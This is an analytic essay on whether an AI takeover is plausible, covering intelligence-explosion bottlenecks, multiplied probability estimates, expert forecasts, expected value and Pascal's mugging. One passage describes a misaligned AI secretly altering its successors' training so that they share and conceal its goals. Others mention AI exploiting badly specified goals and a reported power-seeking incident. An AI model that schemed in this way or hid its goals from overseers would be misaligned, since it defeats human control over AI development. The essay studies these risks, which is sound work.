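Researchers need chips for experiments too. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can sometimes avoid large experiments by extrapolating from small ones, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. An AI that was better at choosing experiments might need fewer of them, which would ease the shortage of chips but not end it.

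Data could run short as well. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly got around this by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which works well for mathematics and programming.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim is extraordinary and that its defenders haven't produced the strong evidence it needs, although he accepts for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence.

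Rapid growth often stops. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century. In 1960, a well-known model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

He also compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch but the rest are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Researchers doubled the capacity of computer chips about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold over that period.

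The estimates that Chan and colleagues use already take this into account, because *r* compares the growth of research effort with the progress it produces. The chip figures give some support to the expectation of an explosion. Effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while capacity doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity. If the researchers had been programs whose numbers grew with chip capacity, they would have supplied far more effort than this growth required.

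This comparison leaves out the money and factories that the chip industry also required. It also doesn't show what will happen in the future, when discoveries could become harder much more quickly. Thorstad makes the same objection to Chalmers, who supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers says a relatively small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

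The objection that bottlenecks would slow self-improvement is harder to answer. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would become only ten times as fast. Automating 99% of the work would raise the limit to a hundred times. So if a few tasks couldn't be automated, research couldn't accelerate endlessly, but it could still become much too fast for governments to follow.

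Thorstad's last argument is that computing power has grown exponentially while performance has improved only linearly. He cites chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In chess, however, whether improvement is linear depends on the scale. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points to odds of 100 to 1. As Ord points out, when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially. Neither scale is clearly the right one. This objection about scale is weaker for weather forecasting, where chaos limits accuracy however much computing power is available.

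Even if Thorstad is right, the danger could remain, because an AI might not need to be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people to take control. But slower growth would help, as he argues, by giving rival systems time to catch up and people time to learn from early problems.

### Machines already help to build machines

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that people have always used their latest tools to build the next ones. If this process leads to an explosion, we might wonder why one hasn't happened yet. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who gives the example of the chip maker Intel, whose engineers design new chips on computers that contain its earlier ones. Faster chips allow better simulations, which help them design even faster chips. Intel grew for decades, but its growth slowed as it became larger.

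Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect AI to differ from Intel's loop, in which computers did only part of the work. If computers had done half of it, making them infinitely fast would only have doubled the speed of design, because engineers would still have had to do the other half. AI systems are taking over a growing share of AI research, so each improvement speeds up more of the process. If they took over all of it, human work would no longer limit its speed.

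Vinding replies that if a million times as many programmers suddenly became available, hardware and energy would become the next bottlenecks. To overcome them, we would need to expand the whole economy, which people and machines are already trying to do. Computers have improved exponentially for decades, yet economic growth has been fairly stable and has even declined a little.

This is a good argument against expecting AI to transform the whole economy within weeks. It is less convincing against rapid progress in software, because new software can run on chips a company already owns. How long that progress could last depends on how much AI could improve without more hardware, which nobody knows.

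### Would better AI research bring better knowledge of the world?

An AI is unusually well suited to AI research because it can change a line of code, run an experiment and read the result, sometimes within minutes, and repeat this thousands of times. Its knowledge of how to improve AI could therefore grow quickly. A takeover would also require knowledge of people, factories and governments, and present world models have serious gaps in these areas.

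Ord stresses that current models of an explosion describe growth in efficiency or labour, not intelligence. When *A* measures efficiency, raising it tenfold allows ten times as many copies of an AI to run on the same chips, but no copy is any smarter. If an AI misjudges how a government would respond to a threat, a million copies of it may all make the same mistake. Chan and colleagues try to include gains in capability too, by assuming that they increase the effective number of researchers proportionally. They admit this is questionable, because a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

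Ord thinks such models probably understate what could happen, since an AI that could do research would try to become smarter as well as cheaper to run. But he warns that some measures of progress can rise sharply while important abilities lag behind. Suppose an AI makes one mistake an hour on some task, then one a day, then one a year, and finally none. The average time between its mistakes has become infinite, but the only change is that it now does that task perfectly.

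Some improvements would help in almost every field. An AI that invented a better way to learn from a few examples could use it on politics as well as on programming. Chalmers similarly argues that even if skill at design doesn't itself bring other abilities, it may bring the ability to build systems that have them. Such improvements could shorten the time an AI needs to learn a new subject, but it would still need evidence to learn from. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because it had the exact rules of chess. An AI that practised coups in a simulated country would learn the rules of the simulation, which might be wrong in ways that matter for a real coup.

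In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) used computer simulations to study how slow experiments limit an intelligent agent. The agent had to find improvements by testing one hypothesis after another, and many hypotheses were useless. A more intelligent agent was better at choosing which to test. Each test took 1 unit of time in a digital field and 100 in a physical one. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed about 9 units to find all the improvements in the digital field and about 900 in the physical one.

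Intelligence still helped a great deal. In the physical field, an agent that picked the best hypothesis 90% of the time, and otherwise chose at random, was almost nine times as fast as one that did so only 10% of the time. But no agent could go faster than the tests allowed, because Luuk gave them all the same testing time. Since this limit was built into the simulation, the result illustrates the argument without proving it. A clever researcher can often invent a quicker test or run many tests at once, but some delays would remain. For example, a study of whether patients survive for five years after a treatment has to include a five-year wait.

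An AI wouldn't have to discover everything by experiment. People have already recorded a great deal about how factories and governments work, and an AI that reasons better than we do might draw conclusions from those records that we have missed. This would help least where success depends on unwritten know-how or on how people would respond to something unprecedented.

Better reasoning would also leave much of the physical world unchanged. Vinding asks us to imagine that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars wouldn't go any faster, and power stations wouldn't supply any more energy. Many of these machines already achieve 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so even a brilliant engineer could double their efficiency only once or twice. People could build more machines, but that would take materials, energy and time.

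We should therefore expect uneven progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect research to speed up most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect less acceleration in drug development and particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. Hacking should also improve quickly, because a program can try an attack and see at once whether it worked. An AI may quickly get better at persuading individuals too, since they can respond within minutes. Learning to run a national power grid, or to predict how an army would react to an ultimatum, would probably take longer.

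An AI that improved itself rapidly might become far better than any human at software but only a little better than before at predicting people, and it would still depend on them.

Rapid progress would still make it harder for people to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that speeding up technology while people stay the same is like slowing people down. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. OpenAI took about eight weeks to get from the first warning signs of the Hugging Face incident to a full account of it. At ten times the present pace, AI would advance as much in those eight weeks as it now does in about a year and a half.

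A misaligned AI might not need to understand politics or factories to begin a takeover. Chan and colleagues warn that if people left AI research to AI, it could secretly influence the development of its successors. For example, it might alter their training so that they shared its goals and hid them. This would require great skill in AI research, the field where its skill would grow fastest. Later systems that understood the world better could then carry out the rest of the takeover.

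## How probable is a takeover if one doubts the premises?

A person can doubt that machines have real goals, that they understand people and that they will improve quickly, without being certain about any of it. To estimate the probability of a takeover given these doubts, researchers break the question into smaller ones and multiply the probabilities they assign to each. The result depends heavily on which smaller questions they choose.

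### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigned a probability to each of the six premises in his version of the takeover argument. The premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
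| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% |

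The first five premises describe a takeover, and their probabilities multiply to 5.4%. Including the sixth lowers the result to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The first two premises have become easier to accept since then, and someone who treats both as certain but keeps his original numbers for the rest also gets about 10%.

Carlsmith warns against relying on the exact figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

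Long arguments also tend to produce low probabilities, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Someone who gives each of six premises 80% gets 26% for the conclusion. If she splits each premise into two and gives every half 80%, she gets 7%, though she has learned nothing new about AI.

It is also hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The fifth probability assumes a world where AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who forgets this might answer 10% instead of 40%, which would cut the total to 1.3%. The estimate also leaves out some routes to catastrophe, such as dangerous systems that someone builds out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these.

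Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages are misleading when our uncertainty about the steps spans several orders of magnitude. The paper's best estimate for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and Bates thinks the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But a few high-risk possibilities can still matter a great deal. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the risk is most likely 1%, but someone betting on the outcome should use the average of 5.9%.

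### Multiplying the failures

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could survive. They describe four:

- The science proves too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

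Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failing. A pessimist who gives each way a 10% chance of working puts the risk at 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Someone who gives each a 50% chance puts it at 6.25%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance puts it at 0.01%. The optimist's estimate for each way of surviving is nine times the pessimist's, but the resulting risk of destruction is 6,561 times lower.

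Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable and think the risk is at least 5%. To arrive at a lower figure, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI has to be at least 75% confident that the third or fourth protection will then work.

Both methods multiply probabilities, so both give lower answers as the list gets longer. Someone who has no idea what to think and assigns 50% to each item gets 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25% from the four ways of surviving. Leonard Dung suggested a fifth way, in which many superintelligent systems exist and the safe ones restrain the others. Assigning 50% to that as well would halve the second figure to 3.1%.

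Dung concluded that the method gives only an upper bound, since humanity might survive in ways that nobody has listed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in principle, but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but a friend who stays away will probably do so for a reason on it. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because we know from experience why people miss parties and have no such experience with superintelligent machines.

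The two estimates also cover different events. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and include destruction by terrorists who use AI. They leave out a future in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their own lives. That future would count as a takeover if people had not granted that power and could not take it back.

In both methods, each probability should take the earlier ones into account, because several protections can fail for the same reason. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each of four protections has an 80% chance of failing, and if it is slow, each has a 20% chance. Considered separately, each protection has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these gives 6.25%. The correct probability that all four fail is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, about 21%. Once the first protection has failed, progress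 is probably fast, so the chance that the second will fail rises from 50% to 68%.

### How sure are you of the objection?

Someone who accepts an objection to the takeover argument may want to use the probability of takeover that would be right if the objection were sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this is a mistake. If *c* is your confidence that the reassuring argument is sound, *p* is the risk if it is sound and *q* is the risk if it is flawed, then

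$$\text{overall risk}=c\,p+(1-c)\,q$$

The last term covers the possibility that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument contains a serious error, and that if it does, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

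Now take someone who is 80% sure, perhaps after reading Searle, that a takeover would require consciousness. If it does, she puts the risk at 0.1%, and if it doesn't, at 10%. Her overall estimate should be

$$0.8\times 0.001+0.2\times 0.1=0.0208$$

or about 2.1%. That is about 21 times the figure she would use if she were certain of the objection, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong.

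| Confidence that takeover requires consciousness | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.11% |

At 99% confidence the risk is ten times lower than at 80%, but still twice as high as it would be if she were certain. It's hard to see how anyone could be 99% sure of this objection. Philosophers have argued about the Chinese room since 1980 without agreeing, and no experiment has settled the matter. Even physicists make mistakes about safety. Ord and colleagues report that a particle collider at Brookhaven had been running for five years before anyone noticed a flaw in an important argument that it was safe. The corrected argument still found the risk to be tiny, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

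Ord and colleagues also distinguish between a theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculations. All three must be right for an argument to hold. Searle's theory that computers have no real motives could be correct even if, as Häggström argues, it gives us no reason to feel safe. Someone who is 80% sure of the theory, but only 30% sure that safety follows from it, should be just 24% sure of the whole argument. With the same risks of 0.1% and 10%, her estimate rises to 7.6%.

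The 0.1% figure also assumes that developers are very unlikely to build a conscious AI. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that they will, and that a conscious AI would carry the same 10% risk, then the risk is 3% even if takeover requires consciousness. Her overall estimate becomes 4.4%.

The formula also lowers the estimates of confident pessimists. Someone might think the risk is 99% if a particular argument that AI will take over is sound and 5% if it isn't. If he is only half convinced by the argument, he should put the risk at 52%.

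### Objections that fail together

A second objection helps most if it could still hold when the first is wrong. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that such a black hole should evaporate at once. They added that otherwise, cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that destroyed certain dense stars, yet astronomers can still see those stars. So the stars give us a reason not to worry even if the theory of evaporation is wrong.

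Suppose you are 80% confident in each of three objections to takeover, based on AI's lack of consciousness, its poor world models and its dependence on people. Suppose also that the risk is 0.1% if any of them is right and 10% if all three are wrong. If the objections are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%, and the overall risk is about 0.2%. But they may not be independent, and if they tend to be wrong together, the risk is higher.

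But perhaps all three objections depend on the assumption that future AI systems will have much the same limits as today's. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and all three objections fail when it is, you can still be 80% confident in each one individually. The chance that all three fail is then slightly over 10%, and the overall risk is 1.1%, about six times as high as before.

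David Pearce's doubt that machines can predict people is linked to his doubt about machine consciousness, because it depends largely on his theory of what conscious minds can do. A person who finds both doubts persuasive therefore has less protection against error than she might think.

### Who gives which number, and for what?

In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems that pursue goals would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but his definition doesn't require it. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the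 chance at "something like a coin flip".

A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers took no precautions that would slow them down much (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that he thinks superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time.

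Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month had influenced Christiano's view.

Forecasting panels give much lower numbers, but for catastrophes rather than takeovers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June in which experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The institute had asked about a catastrophe of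 the same size in an earlier tournament, with results published in 2023. The participants included superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in 2026, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts in 2026, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Specialists in the earlier tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
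| Superforecasters in the earlier tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

An accident with AI-controlled weapons could count as such a catastrophe if it killed enough people, but a takeover that left everyone alive would not. This table therefore doesn't give the probability of a takeover, or an upper or lower limit on it.

Timing explains part of the gap between Christiano and the panel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI existed, and expected this to happen around 2050. But timing can't explain all of the gap, because even when the experts assumed that AI would match the best humans by 2030, their median probability of a catastrophe by that year was only 1%. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective measures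 first. The survey also closed in June, before the Hugging Face incident.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. An AI can seek power and fail, so the result is better evidence about the early steps of the takeover argument than about its conclusion.

People who know about AI risk also disagree about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about an existential catastrophe. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field.

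Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI was a large existential risk or that it wasn't. At the time, there was strong evidence that AI systems exploited badly specified goals, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. The Hugging Face incident has since cast doubt on the second point, but it is only weak evidence about a takeover.

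### Are the numbers worth anything?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on such estimates. They accept that waiting for concrete evidence could mean waiting until it's too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and, for example, don't worry much about alien invasions. They think putting a number on speculation makes it look more solid than it is.

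They object to forecasts of rare, unique or distant events unless the system involved is purely physical. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid. For an AI takeover, there are no past cases to count and no law of nature to calculate from, so forecasters have to use their judgement, and we can't easily check whose is good.

If you think a forecaster who says 10% for the coming year and one who says 0.1% are equally likely to be right, a year without a takeover lowers the first forecaster's chance of being right only from 50% to 47%. You would learn almost nothing about which of them to trust. Carlsmith's changes of mood also support the criticism, since a government could hardly base a law on a number that might be ten times higher the next day.

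An employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because we can track who consistently predicts AI progress well. For example, in April and May, the experts on the 2026 panel expected the best AI system at the end of the year to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours. If the experts keep underestimating progress, we should give less weight to their late date for human-level AI. However, someone who predicts progress well could still be wrong about how dangerous the resulting systems will be.

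*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a more basic reply. People who manage risks often have to act on imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that ignores takeover because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the probability were low, and it has no better evidence for that. Unreliable estimates don't justify assuming that the probability is high either.

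The criticism applies most strongly to treating a single figure as a measurement. Carlsmith published his numbers mainly so that others could say where they disagreed, which they can't do with a phrase like "significant risk". Someone who rejects his 5% can replace his 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems with her own figure and recalculate the total. If she chooses 4%, her total is about 0.5%, and her debate with Carlsmith should be about how hard it is to make AI safe.

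## If the probability is small, should the stakes decide what we do?

In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, Michael Huemer says he thinks an AI takeover is improbable, but he accepts that we should try to avoid building an evil superintelligence because the consequences would be so large. He is glad that researchers are working on AI safety. He also wants AI development to continue, because he thinks advanced AI is more likely to save humanity from extinction than to cause it, for example by helping to design a defence against asteroids or find a cure for a pandemic.

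Asteroids do little to support that comparison. One more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about every 150 million years, so the chance of such an impact in the next century is less than one in a million. If AI had even a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, it would add far more risk than a perfect asteroid defence would remove. Pandemics and wars are more serious threats, but AI could make them either more or less dangerous. Huemer may be right overall, but he gives no estimates of these risks.

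### Counting expected deaths

A common way to weigh an unlikely disaster is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online introduction to the subject, compares a charity that is certain to save one person with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but its expected value is ten lives saved.

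About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If AI has a 2% chance of killing them all, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 8.3 billion, or 166 million. Even a one-in-a-million chance gives 8,300 expected deaths. These calculations use the probability of extinction, which is lower than the probability of a takeover if some takeovers would leave people alive.

Safety measures are unlikely to remove the whole risk, so the value of each depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1.99%. It would save 830,000 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each. Many governments would consider that a bargain, but a donor might save more people by paying for mosquito nets. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) cites a 2019 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of a young child for every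 $3,710 it receives.

The comparison changes if future generations count. In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, assuming a population of a billion for a billion years. If extinction would prevent all those lives, the same research programme saves a trillion of them in expectation, at a cost of one cent each. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad quotes this passage in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

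Bostrom's paper also does the calculation with 10⁵² future lives. He gives that estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and considers reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. In *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader tried to reproduce the result and couldn't make sense of it. The quoted inputs multiply to 10³⁰ lives, but Bostrom states 10²⁰. The figures differ by a factor of ten billion, though either would make the tiny reduction look more valuable than almost anything else we could do.

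### Pascal's mugging

Maximizing expected value can lead to absurd choices when the stakes are large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky invented an example in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him money. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned it into a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun.

The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to pay back many times the amount the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times, since the man probably doesn't have that much. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in his wallet is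 worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

A 2% risk of extinction is different because it matters even if we count only the people already alive. People buy insurance against much less likely events, such as their house burning down. If the risk were one in a trillion, however, the expected number of deaths among living people would be 0.0083. To make that risk seem urgent, we would have to add something like Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people, which raises the figure to 10,000. The case for acting would then depend entirely on the huge number, as it does in the mugger's offer.

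Someone might face a 2% risk and still have almost no influence over it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) imagines a mugger in a present-day pub asking Pascal to buy him a pint. The mugger relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and on the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it. If buying the pint had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, it would save 10,000 future lives in expectation, and no one could justify spending the money on dinner instead.

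EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on large risks to voting, which most people don't regard as falling for a mugging. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but millions of votes together do. Similarly, if 10,000 safety researchers lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by about one in a million on average. This is a good defence of joining a project that will probably make a difference, but not of joining one that would have only a one in a trillion chance of working even if everyone joined.

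Our use of safety measures such as seat belts is also poor evidence that we should make large sacrifices for small probabilities. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, but denies that this makes it intuitive to sacrifice any amount for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas halting a technology that could cure diseases might mean giving up a great deal.

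### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any theory that takes a 2% risk seriously and ignores the mugger has a major drawback.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" describes a case in which you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

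There are three ways to respond:

- A reckless theory accepts every swap. It gives up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something big enough.
- A timid theory rejects one of the swaps. It implies that a slight drop in probability sometimes outweighs any increase in the prize.
- A non-transitive theory holds that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first.

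Wilkinson calls the reckless view fanaticism and defends it. Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. Wilkinson admits that this seems absurd but argues that the alternatives are worse.

Timid theories have trouble with ordinary probabilities. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that no increase in the number of lives saved would make up for lowering that chance to 9.9%. Beckstead and Thomas then change the machine so that it saves 10,000 people, but in 1% of cases it malfunctions and saves only 999. That is surely better. Next they make it save 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves a vast number of people with a probability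 of 9.9% and otherwise nobody. Every change was an improvement, so the final machine should be better than the original, which contradicts the timid theory.

A natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how valuable the world can be. The value of what we do would then depend on how close the world already is to that limit. Wilkinson objects that our choices would depend on remote events that we can't affect. For example, how much a government should spend on AI safety might depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt.

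Wilkinson also questions whether our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. In another experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1% risk of takeover is too small to bother with. They are weaker support for fanaticism, because people who misjudge a 1% chance may still be right to refuse a bet with a one in 10 quadrillion chance of winning.

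Fanaticism has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory will value any chance of an infinite reward above any finite good, even a certain one. Someone who accepted such a theory might have to neglect both AI safety and malaria to pursue a tiny chance of eternal life.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Pascal could then refuse to give the mugger his wallet. But we can divide almost any outcome into possibilities that are each very improbable. If you have a 50% chance of ten more happy years, you have a far smaller chance of any particular sequence of days. If we treated the probability of each sequence as zero, we would give no value to the chance of ten happy years.

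The choice of threshold matters too. If we ignore any risk below one in a million, a company could run a hundred experiments that each had a one in ten million chance of killing everyone, even though together they would carry a risk of about one in 100,000. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who ignores a possibility will be indifferent between a small risk of it and a much smaller one. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists the arbitrariness of the threshold as one of the main objections to ignoring small probabilities.

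The dispute has little effect on someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2%. That is well above any threshold meant to rule out Pascal's mugging, and a timid theory can still treat the deaths of 8.3 billion people as a terrible loss. The dispute matters much more to someone who thinks the risk is one in a trillion but wants to act because of the number of people who might live in the future.

### How much future would we gain?

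David Thorstad objects to the arithmetic behind the largest figures. In his sum, Bostrom assumes that if humanity avoids a catastrophe, it can expect to enjoy the whole billion years. But if humanity survives this century, it will face other dangers in the next one. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century would have to be below about two in a million.

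Suppose instead that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, *r*, and that each century we survive is worth *v*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

$$v+v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+\cdots=\frac{v}{r}$$

With a risk of 20% per century, that is only five centuries' worth. Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. Our chance of surviving it rises by *fr*, so the gain is

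$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv$$

The *r* cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. If we lowered the risk by one millionth of a percentage point, and a billion people lived in each century, we would save 50 lives in expectation instead of Bostrom's hundred million.

The gain is larger if life keeps improving. If the second century is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is *fv*/*r*. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, this formula implies that someone who thinks the risk is 100 times higher than you do should be 100 times less enthusiastic about reducing it, and that at a risk of 20% per century the gain can't exceed five times the value of a single century.

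This is awkward for people who argue both that humanity is in great danger and that reducing the danger has astronomical value. Their usual answer is that the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, surviving would be worth about a million centuries. A safe superintelligence might lower the risk that far by helping people prevent wars and pandemics. Even a 1% chance of this would make surviving worth about 10,000 centuries in expectation. So Thorstad's objection shows that the large figures depend on a claim about the distant future that we have little evidence for, though it doesn't refute the figures.

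Thorstad also objects that estimates like Bostrom's assume people will fill the available space. Birth rates have fallen in most countries, so there may be far fewer people in the future than the Earth could support.

People who believe in a vast future don't have to work only on preventing extinction, either. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the long-term future rival it in expected value. None of these objections affects the 166 million expected deaths among people now alive.

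### What should a precautionary principle require?

Some people want to prevent a takeover without calculating expected values, and appeal instead to the precautionary principle, a rule common in environmental law. As *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* states it, when significant harm is possible and delay may have irreversible consequences, governments shouldn't postpone preventive measures just because the science is uncertain. The paper argues that this is a general principle of international law and that, because of the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI.

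The principle is attractive if you doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of a takeover. But it can't guide decisions until someone specifies how plausible the danger must be, which harms count, and what governments must do about them.

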